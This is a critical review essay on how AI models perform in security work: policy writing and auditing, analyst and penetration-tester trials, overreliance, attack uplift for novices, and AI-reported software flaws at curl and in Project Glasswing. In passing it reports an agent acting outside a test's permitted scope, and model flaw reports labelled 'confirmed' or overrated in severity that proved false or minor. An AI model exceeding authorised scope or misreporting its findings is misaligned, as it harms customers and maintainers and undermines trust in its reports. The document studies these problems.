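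In two of the sample reports, the tool marked 8 of its 14 labels (57%) as "high" confidence. Across the benchmark, no more than 42% of its labels matched the analysts'. If the samples are typical, at most about 73% of the "high" labels are correct (42/57). Reaching that figure would require every correct label to be marked "high", so the real one is probably lower. One sample gives high confidence to "Indicator Removal", the label for erasing traces of an attack, because the attackers changed firewall rules and made a drive writable, which is not the same as erasing traces.

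Small models that check policies have a similar problem. In *ReCon*, a benchmark of such models, each verdict came with a confidence score. In worked examples on two security controls, the score was 30 for every "fail" verdict and 90 or 95 for every "pass". One model, Gemma 3, gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence verdicts would skip the approvals, where mistakes are most dangerous.

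Chen and colleagues turned the models' randomness down almost to zero, which makes a benchmark easier to repeat. As a result, their scores don't show how much two drafts of the same report would differ under ordinary settings. Measuring this requires several runs on the same input, as in a study of password rules described below.

### A clause that nobody can enforce

Policies are harder to judge than threat reports because they tell people what to do. A grader marking relevance, accuracy and clarity could easily give full marks to this invented clause from a clinic's security policy: "Staff shall apply critical updates promptly and in line with best practice."

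Suppose a clinic's security policy tells staff to install critical updates "promptly", and a server goes 20 days without one. Nobody can say whether anyone has broken the rule, because "promptly" sets no deadline and "staff" could mean anyone from the receptionist to the owner. A better clause would be: "The practice manager must ensure that every server holding patient data receives critical updates within seven days of release, and must record the reason for any exception and the date it ends." An auditor can check that against the server's records. The clause may still not suit the clinic. For example, the practice manager may have no authority over the company that runs the servers, and a grader who doesn't know the clinic would miss this.

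### GPT-4's ransomware advice

McIntosh, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early and much-quoted claim that a model could write better policies than people, in *Harnessing GPT-4 for generation of cybersecurity GRC policies* (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance). They asked GPT-4 for advice on ransomware attacks in which criminals steal data and threaten to publish it, then compared its answers with published documents from Trend Micro, the SANS Institute, NIST and the national cyber security centres of Britain and the Netherlands.

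GPT-4 had two rounds. The first used general questions. For the second, experts helped to improve the questions, partly with material from the documents it was competing against. The second-round results came out on top in every comparison:

| Source of advice | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SANS Institute | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
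| GPT-4, first round | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4, second round | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

McIntosh and colleagues say they use game theory to calculate the effectiveness score, comparing the Nash equilibrium of a game between a defender and an attacker under each policy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. To find one, they would have needed to list each side's options and estimate both sides' payoffs for each combination. Their formula instead adds up the defender's payoffs over all combinations, including those with options that no sensible attacker would choose.

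The published scores don't seem to use even that formula. They are plain averages of four marks, for scope, practicality, up-to-date information and expertise. Trend Micro received 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.85, which average 0.85. GPT-4's second round received 0.9 for all four, so it scored 0.90. The calculation doesn't include an attacker, and the score is a grader's opinion. McIntosh and colleagues do not describe who the graders were, how many took part or whether they knew which advice came from GPT-4.

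The completeness score has a different fault. It can't show which of two policies is more complete, because its formula, the Jaccard score that CyberSOCEval also uses, measures how similar they are. In the paper's example, GPT-4 covers 30 issues and the human policy 25, which gives 25/30, or 0.83. Swapping the two policies would give the same score. If GPT-4 had covered only the same 25 issues as the human policy, it would have scored a perfect 1.

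The completeness scores also conflict with the study's written comparison. According to that comparison, the Dutch document does not cover people, technology or strategic direction at all. Yet it scored 0.86 for coverage, higher than GPT-4's first-round output, which touched on every area.

The comparison was also uneven. In the second round, the researchers asked GPT-4 for very comprehensive advice covering people, process and technology, then judged completeness by coverage of the same three areas. They generated at least three answers to each question and selected the most coherent and relevant. The human documents had other purposes. The Dutch one is an incident response plan, and the one credited to the SANS Institute advises governments. The address listed for the latter belongs to another organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology.

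The study shows that GPT-4 could already produce broad, sensible-sounding advice in 2023, and that better questions improved the advice. It doesn't support the claim that the model outperformed people. The efficiency scores don't support that claim either, because McIntosh and colleagues give no actual costs for any of the policies.

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same assignment. Thorat and Ringenberg propose one in *Vision*, a paper for a workshop at the 2025 NDSS security conference. Students and professionals would write a policy for how a fictional company should handle reports of software flaws, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The researchers would compare each policy with the international standard, ISO 29147, and a second person would check about a fifth of the qualitative grading.

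The paper is a plan for a study, so it has no results. All participants will write without ChatGPT first, so any improvement when they use it could come from knowing the company and the standard better by then. Having half of them start with ChatGPT would be an easy fix. Thorat and Ringenberg themselves point out that the students will work in groups of four and the professionals alone, which makes it hard to separate the effects of experience and teamwork.

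### Policies that a computer has to follow

Some policies end up as settings or code, which makes part of the grading easier. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, asked seven models to turn written password rules into the file that many Linux computers use to enforce them. They ran each request five times and compared the five files with one another and with a correct file written by hand.

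Bloom returned a blank file every time. It had the highest consistency score, 100%, because five blank files are identical. It also did well on correctness, because Linux applies its default for any missing setting, and the defaults were often right. For two of the requests, the correct settings were exactly the defaults, so the blank files got full marks.

For one request, three of the five files from Cohere's model left out the equals sign in some settings, so the computer would not have enforced the policy even if the numbers were correct. Cohere's model was still the most consistent after Bloom on real settings. Linux ignores invented settings, so they were less harmful than they sound. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini invented fewer than one per file on average.

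Vaidya and colleagues compared the files setting by setting, so these failures barely affected the scores. A more direct test would be to install each file and try passwords that the policy should accept or reject. A blank file would then fail whenever the policy was stricter than the defaults.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) does something similar for rules about who may access what. It turns the written rule into code, checks that the code compiles, and runs it on cases it should allow and cases it should refuse. But the system creates these cases from its own interpretation of the rule. If it treats "managers" as "all staff", the code and the tests could share the mistake, and the code would still pass. Somebody who knows what the rule means should write at least a few of the cases.

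Another kind of policy sets limits on an AI application, such as which requests a human-resources assistant may answer. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract these rules from the design documents of two applications at a company, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. Security engineers wrote their own policies for comparison. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the human-resources application and 19.4% for the security one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2.8% of the security rules, although everything it found was correct.

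Even so, the company's security engineers reviewed policies from this system and deployed them after minimal changes. Part of the explanation may be that the comparison was strict and missed rules worded differently. A more worrying possibility is that the reviewers didn't notice what was missing. A missing rule is harder to spot than a bad one because the reviewer must already have it in mind. Reviewers would be much better placed to catch omissions if they listed the most important rules before opening the model's draft.

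Kholkar and Ahuja then tested how well models enforced the policies, using 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. GPT-4o made the right decision in 68 to 73% of cases. They consider this useful as a first line of defence, with people handling the ambiguous cases. Its usefulness depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Mostly blocking harmless requests would annoy staff, but mostly letting harmful ones through would make the model a poor defence.

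### Checking policies against a standard

Checking an existing policy is easier to grade than writing a new one, because an auditor can give a verdict on each control. An earlier system, MACAW, used GPT-4o mini to check policies. *ReCon* examined whether a smaller organisation could do this on an ordinary computer, without sending its policies to an outside company.

The researchers collected three real sets of policies from certified auditors, along with the auditors' verdicts on the 93 controls in the international standard ISO 27002. One set covered 21 of the controls, another 55, and the third all 93. The researchers then had eight small open-weight models assess the same controls using each of 12 ways of searching the documents, which produced 26,784 verdicts.

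The auditors approved 169 of the 279 controls in the three sets, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 60.6% of the time. The table compares this baseline with some of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on controls the auditors approved and the success rate on those they rejected.

| Model | Agreement with auditors (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cohen's kappa |
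|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1, larger version | 80.7 | 75.0 | 0.528 |
| Granite 4.1, smaller version | 76.3 | 73.4 | 0.458 |
| Llama 3.2 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 0.308 |
| Mistral | 65.6 | 54.6 | 0.109 |
| Approving everything | 60.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Mistral agreed with the auditors on almost two thirds of the controls, but its kappa was barely higher than it would have been if the model had approved every control. The larger Granite model was clearly useful, though it disagreed with the auditors on about one control in five. How bad this is depends on how often two auditors would disagree with each other, which the study did not measure.

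Some errors came from the set-up. The models received the requirement along with passages from the policy, and several confused the two. One reported that a policy mentioned data masking (hiding sensitive values), when only the requirement did. Labelling the two texts more clearly might help. The fully covered policy set contains no gaps, so it can't test whether a model would miss one.

Saha and Shukla used a larger standard and allowed for partial coverage. Their system, PACE, checked the policies of two organisations against 1,007 controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Measured against experts' verdicts, its F1 scores were 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for the other, and it did better than simpler methods such as keyword search. The experts also generally agreed with the gaps it identified.

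These scores look much better than *ReCon*'s, but the two studies used different models, standards and measures. F1 scores also aren't corrected for chance, so on *ReCon*'s data the program that approves everything would have an F1 score of 75% for the approved controls, despite its kappa of 0. The results for PACE's two organisations are easier to compare because the method was the same. It scored six points lower on one organisation's policies than on the other's, so a company should test such a tool on a sample of its own controls before relying on it.

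An earlier version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Cybersecurity Policy Compliance Assessment Against Security Control Standards*, called the system PROPARAG and described it as assessing policies autonomously. The current version has the same F1 scores but presents PACE as an aid to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. The newer description fits the evidence better, because even a 10% error rate would mean about 100 mistakes among the 1,007 controls. A reviewer can catch a mistaken "fully covered" by reading the passages that PACE cites, but a mistaken "not covered" takes longer to catch because the search may have missed the relevant passage.

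## Studies of people doing security work with a model's help

A reviewer who checks a model's work may catch its mistakes or may get used to approving whatever it produces. Testing the model alone can't show which will happen, so some researchers test people and models together.

### A model's score and its help to a person

In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues had 40 penetration testers each examine a copy of the same test network for eight hours. Half of them could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, through the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a tester. Each security problem was worth from 1 point, for a minor piece of information, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine.

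| | Testers alone (20) | Testers with the model (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding in the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Actions outside the permitted scope, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Testers who had the agent got into the internal network more than four times as often as testers who didn't, even though the agent never got in on its own. The agent alone scored higher than the average assisted tester, although a single run is a rough measure. The highest individual score, 158, came from a tester without the model.

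Yu and colleagues paired testers with similar experience and randomly gave one tester in each pair the model. If the testers had chosen for themselves, the keenest might have taken the model, and they would have done better even without it. With random assignment, the average difference between the groups is a fair estimate of how much the model helped. The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would almost never happen if the model made no difference.

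An older study from Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), used a weaker design. In it, 62 employees spent an hour on hacking exercises with a search engine, then an hour on different exercises with the search engine and Llama 3. Because everyone worked in that order, gains from practice could be mistaken for help from the model, and tiredness could hide such help.

The out-of-scope actions matter because a customer authorises a penetration test only for certain machines. Fifteen assisted testers went beyond those machines, compared with two unassisted testers. Four people took 87% of the assisted group's 505 out-of-scope actions, but even without those four, more assisted than unassisted testers went out of scope. Assisted testers also produced more findings, but less than three times as many, so extra activity is unlikely to explain the whole increase in out-of-scope behaviour.

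### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft has run several trials of Security Copilot, its own assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them, one with 149 novices in October 2023 and one with 147 professionals in the following months. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had Copilot. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one through a hijacked email account. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

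| Average result | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Copilot raised the novices' multiple-choice score by 35% and the professionals' by 7%. Novices with Copilot scored slightly higher than professionals without it. This comparison overstates how much Copilot helps, because the tasks closely matched its features and the professionals had to work without their usual tools.

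The summaries are weaker evidence because participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, so the count of key facts partly measures what Copilot wrote. A language model did the counting, without instructions to look for false statements. Novices without Copilot also included more key facts than professionals without it, so the count can't be a very good measure of expertise. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents that did look for errors. Summaries written by the model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while analysts who worked with the model could save effort and produce more readable text.

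Edelman and colleagues report that Copilot saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%. These figures estimate how much longer people without Copilot would have needed to reach the same accuracy. The actual difference for novices was about five minutes, partly because many novices without Copilot gave up. Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, so companies that ask staff how much time a tool saves may get very inflated answers. Professionals took 26% longer to choose the right response with Copilot. This was the shortest task, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

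Microsoft, in *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, called the professionals' results "astounding", though accuracy rose by only 7%. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), which reports a later Microsoft trial, found that administrators using Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Other companies' products seem to help too. Dropzone AI, which sells such an assistant, reports that assisted analysts in a Cloud Security Alliance study of 148 people were 22 to 29% more accurate and 45 to 61% faster. Random assignment protects these results from some kinds of bias, but a seller can still choose tasks that suit its product.

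### Incident times in live operations

Trials last an hour or two and use invented incidents. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied ordinary work using data from live operations. They found that adopting a generative AI tool was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident, and this result held when they varied several modelling decisions.

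But nobody assigned the tool at random, and an organisation that buys it may also be hiring analysts or replacing old software. A statistical model can only allow for differences that appear in the data. Bono, Grana and Xu, who all worked for Microsoft, say they therefore cannot claim that the tool caused the improvement.

Closing incidents faster is also no benefit if analysts close them too early. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) therefore checked reopened incidents and found that adopters had to reopen incidents less often. They also found improvements in three other measures, including the time needed to classify alerts about possible data leaks. They call the results robust, but again could not rule out that unmeasured differences between adopters and non-adopters explain them.

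### What analysts asked GPT-4

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined what security analysts do with a model. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems around the clock. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, supported the study.

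Analysts wanted help with a computer command in 31% of the queries, usually to find out what it did. Another 22% were about writing, such as "make this better", and 11% were about code. Most conversations were short. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, but 11 of the 45 analysts accounted for most of the growth. Three analysts who stopped early did so around the time of an apparent problem, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal.

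Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and keep the decisions for themselves. This may be true, but analysts also had little reason to ask for verdicts, because the model had no access to the company's systems and the rules prohibited confidential data. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because it had no information about the company's normal routines.

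The 4% also counts only questions, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-4 influenced analysts. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended a next step. An analyst could easily adopt that assessment without having asked for it.

Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct or whether the analysts worked faster. The team plans to continue for two more years and to ask the analysts about their experiences, according to SecurityBrief UK.

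### Overreliance and loss of skill

Overreliance means accepting a model's output that one should have checked. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured it with 167 professional analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw a Microsoft agent's verdicts and reasons. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to wrong ones.

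When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without the agent. Analysts with the agent were more careful with emails it had flagged, and when it flagged a harmless email, they weren't significantly more likely than the other group to judge that email malicious.

The analysts had reason to trust the agent, since Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts who saw these verdicts also raised fewer false alarms. In a batch of 20 cleared emails, one of them malicious, they would on average raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.29 more attacks than analysts who didn't see the verdicts. The extra missed attacks would outweigh the avoided false alarms if a missed attack did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is probably true for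 many organisations, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes, while a missed phishing email can let in an intruder.

Bono's answer is to stop showing analysts the emails that the agent clears. This saves a lot of time and accounts for most of his headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and it fell to 5.0 with an agent as accurate as Microsoft's internal measurements suggest. Hiding the cleared emails also removes the last check on them. If a company gets 1,000 reports, 120 of them malicious, and the agent wrongly clears 24 of the malicious ones, all 24 get through when cleared emails are hidden. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would catch about 13 of the 24, and analysts working without the agent would catch about 20.

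Security staff seem to be aware of the risk of relying too much on a model. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and overreliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check the output. One manager described how people keep skipping reviews because the tool has worked so far, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

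Some interviewees said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If so, the novices whose scores rose most in Microsoft's trial are also the least able to notice when Copilot is wrong. An employer might still gain from giving Copilot to novices, but would need experienced staff to check the results.

An analyst in the same study expected colleagues to lose their skills, the way people have forgotten how to read paper maps. None of these studies tested this prediction. A test would have to measure what staff can do without a model before and after months of using one, and compare them with colleagues who never had one.

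### Adoption and confidential data

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 95% of whom had used a language model for this work in the past year. The share among all testers could be lower, because the researchers recruited through public security communities and personal contacts, which may have attracted people interested in AI. Three quarters of the users said they substantially verify a model's output before acting on it. Even if a model could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents said they would keep a person involved, most often to control risks.

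Among respondents who mostly hand the model a whole goal, 43% named going out of scope as one of their main problems. In the trial, all 20 assisted testers began by handing over the whole task, and 15 went out of scope. The figures aren't directly comparable, because respondents could name only two problems. Still, some testers may not notice when they go out of scope, and a log of every machine the agent contacts would be safer than relying on their memory.

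A third of the users said concerns about data and compliance limited their use of models. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, all but one distrusted the companies that provide the models, and almost all thought running a model on their own hardware would largely solve the problem. Yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their work. One security chief said employees forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

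The trials don't measure how much benefit a company would lose by protecting its data. Microsoft's participants had an assistant with access to the whole simulated incident, and no real customer's secrets were at stake. eSentire's analysts could not share confidential material, so the model couldn't see much of what matters in an investigation. A company with similar rules would probably gain less than Microsoft's trials suggest. A trial comparing analysts who had a model with full access, a model with restricted access or no model would give a much better estimate of the loss.

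### Novices attempting attacks

Britain's AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out whether models help less skilled people carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without a model.

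The estimates were generally not statistically significant. If the participants had been split evenly by skill, each group would have had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the 18-point estimate would be about plus or minus 20 points. The trial is therefore compatible with both no uplift and a very large one. The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants who had access to them, so the result applies to models with their safeguards on.

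A few months later, RAND tried the same challenges with newer models working as agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They conclude that anyone who can install the software could now do the same.

This is plausible, but no beginners took part. The researchers monitored the agents and dealt with unresponsive programs, which a beginner might find harder. In at least one case, an agent also used progress left by a different model. The result is strong evidence that the 2025 trial is out of date, but weaker evidence of how many beginners would succeed.

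Competition results suggest that beginners may not gain the most. Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in November 2025. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the best AI-assisted teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as comparable human teams, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. In Microsoft's trial, by contrast, novices gained more than professionals. The contest teams chose whether to use AI, so their results may partly reflect other differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't. The tasks also differed, since Microsoft told its novices exactly which questions to answer, while a contest team has to decide what to try and when to give up.

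Of the trials with published effect sizes, only the one by Yu and colleagues used a 2026 model, and its participants were experienced testers. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 models beat AISI's hardest range by themselves, but none of these trials gave people those models. With models this capable, a beginner might achieve as much as an expert by leaving the agent alone, or an expert might still get much further by steering it. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but defenders may also check their output less. If a model's error rate halves while the share of errors that staff miss doubles, the same number of errors get through.

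## The record of flaws found in real software

The total number of flaws in software in everyday use is unknown, so researchers can only count how many a model reported, how many of those were real and how many the developers fixed. By late 2026, models were reporting flaws much faster than people could check and fix them.

### Big Sleep and other early finds

Big Sleep is Google's agent for finding unknown software flaws. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team that looks for such flaws, announced the agent's first find in real software, a flaw in the widely used open-source database engine SQLite. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

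Google made a stronger claim in 2025, saying it had combined intelligence about attackers with Big Sleep's search to identify another SQLite flaw, which only the attackers knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud says this stopped them in time. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* also relies on Google's account, and outsiders can't easily check how close the attack was. If Google is right, this find clearly reduced risk, because attackers already had the flaw. Most finds come with no such evidence. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes 20 others, all in the third-highest category of urgency, with possible impact ranging from low to high.

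Smaller companies were also getting results. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, a heavily used encryption library, announced twelve previously unknown flaws. The start-up AISLE says its AI system found all twelve, and that it is credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with CVE numbers from 2025. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, agrees with AISLE that these results show what successful AI flaw-finding looks like. The share of a project's flaws that a system found is more informative than the number it found, because the share also reflects what everyone else found in the same code.

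Anthropic has reported larger numbers of flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described 22 flaws that the same model had found in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The Firefox result is better evidence because the browser's developers rated the severity, not the company selling the model.

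### What happened at curl

curl is an open-source tool for transferring data that billions of devices use. In April 2019, the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. By May 2025, people hoping for a payment were flooding it with bogus reports written by language models, according to It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026). Someone had to read each report and work out that it was wrong, which takes much longer than generating it.

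Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, first required people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well either, since they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026, the project got seven submissions within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that curl would stop paying bounties on 31 January.

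Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had also received good reports from people using AI. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) notes that he knew of more than a hundred that had led to fixes. The bug bounties had encouraged people to submit careless reports in the hope of being paid, and ending the payments removed that incentive without banning AI tools.

In May 2026, the curl project received five findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, all labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers concluded that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the AI tools that had already searched curl's code.

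Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports. By early November, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic, 34 of which had been published. He judged that 19 of the published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described low-severity ones. The other nine had not yet been assessed.

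In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic claims that open-source maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive high-quality ones. The reports to curl seem to have improved, since six of the 25 with a verdict described real flaws. But curl's maintainers still spent most of their effort on reports that revealed no vulnerability, and the real flaws were minor. curl is also an unusually hard case, because people and AI tools had already searched its code so thoroughly that few serious flaws may have been left.

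### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could search their own software for flaws. It had decided not to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers.

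*Project Glasswing*, published in May 2026 by the developer, Anthropic, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic argues that software security is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast flaws are found.

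Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000 flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without saying who or what found the flaw. The public record therefore covers only the open-source part of the project and probably understates the total effect.

For that part, Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The figures for 2 November 2026 count quite different things:

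| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check |
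| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, as far as Anthropic knows |
| Marked "fixed" | 217 | Entries with that status in the ledger |

Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 217 are marked fixed, another 4,866 have gone to maintainers, and 193 have not yet been sent. The rest are 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic has withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports these figures but mistakenly gives the 4,866 as "almost 13%" of the 5,276 valid entries. They are 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 candidates.

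### The sceptics' case

The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Garrity could trace 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, up from the 40 that VulnCheck had traced in April. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and advertises its products in these posts, but its figures match the ledger.

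Dividing the 629 known patches by the 5,087 reports gives a repair rate of 12%, which is low. This is a fairer measure than dividing 217 by 37,966, which gives 0.6%, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic doesn't explain why its dashboard shows 629 patches and its ledger only 217. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic adds details to the ledger only some weeks after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it.

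Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so Garrity is also wrong to take the rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws before Anthropic reported them. A flaw that someone else had already reported would normally appear among the 419 withdrawn entries. His worry about delay is still reasonable. In September, he found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

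In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings because it discovered that many duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had therefore probably spent time on the same flaw more than once, so the duplicates may be worse for them than Garrity's explanation suggests.

He has better reason to doubt what Anthropic calls its true positive rate, the 94.2% of reviewed findings that proved real. The calculation is correct, but it covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Most of the findings maintainers now receive haven't been through this review, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to them. The verdicts at curl suggest that the rate is much lower for some projects.

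The models also overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. By May, outside firms had confirmed 62.4% of the model's high and critical ratings. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would often postpone other work for a minor flaw.

### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some patches were hard to detect because nobody had announced them, and maintainers had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

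The first reason mostly no longer applies. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 of them, according to a message that quotes the dashboard (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat lower, because of duplicates and unannounced patches, or higher, because some of the 629 patches must be for later reports.

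Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. At the time, they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average left out flaws that were still unpatched, so in the first weeks it was bound to understate how long patching takes.

The third reason, overworked maintainers, is better supported. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, but they were repairing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Checking findings before reporting them may also help. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, says it reported 120 flaws, each with reproducible evidence, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Those projects may have been easier to deal with in other ways, but 120 well-checked reports are likely to do more good than thousands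 that nobody has time to read.

Anthropic will nevertheless give maintainers less time from January 2027, allowing 30 days instead of 90 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the change to different searchers now finding the same flaw more often, which means a flaw may not stay secret for three months. The policy makes exceptions for flaws that take longer to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure. Anthropic admits in the same announcement that it has not published some serious flaws that are already past the old deadline.

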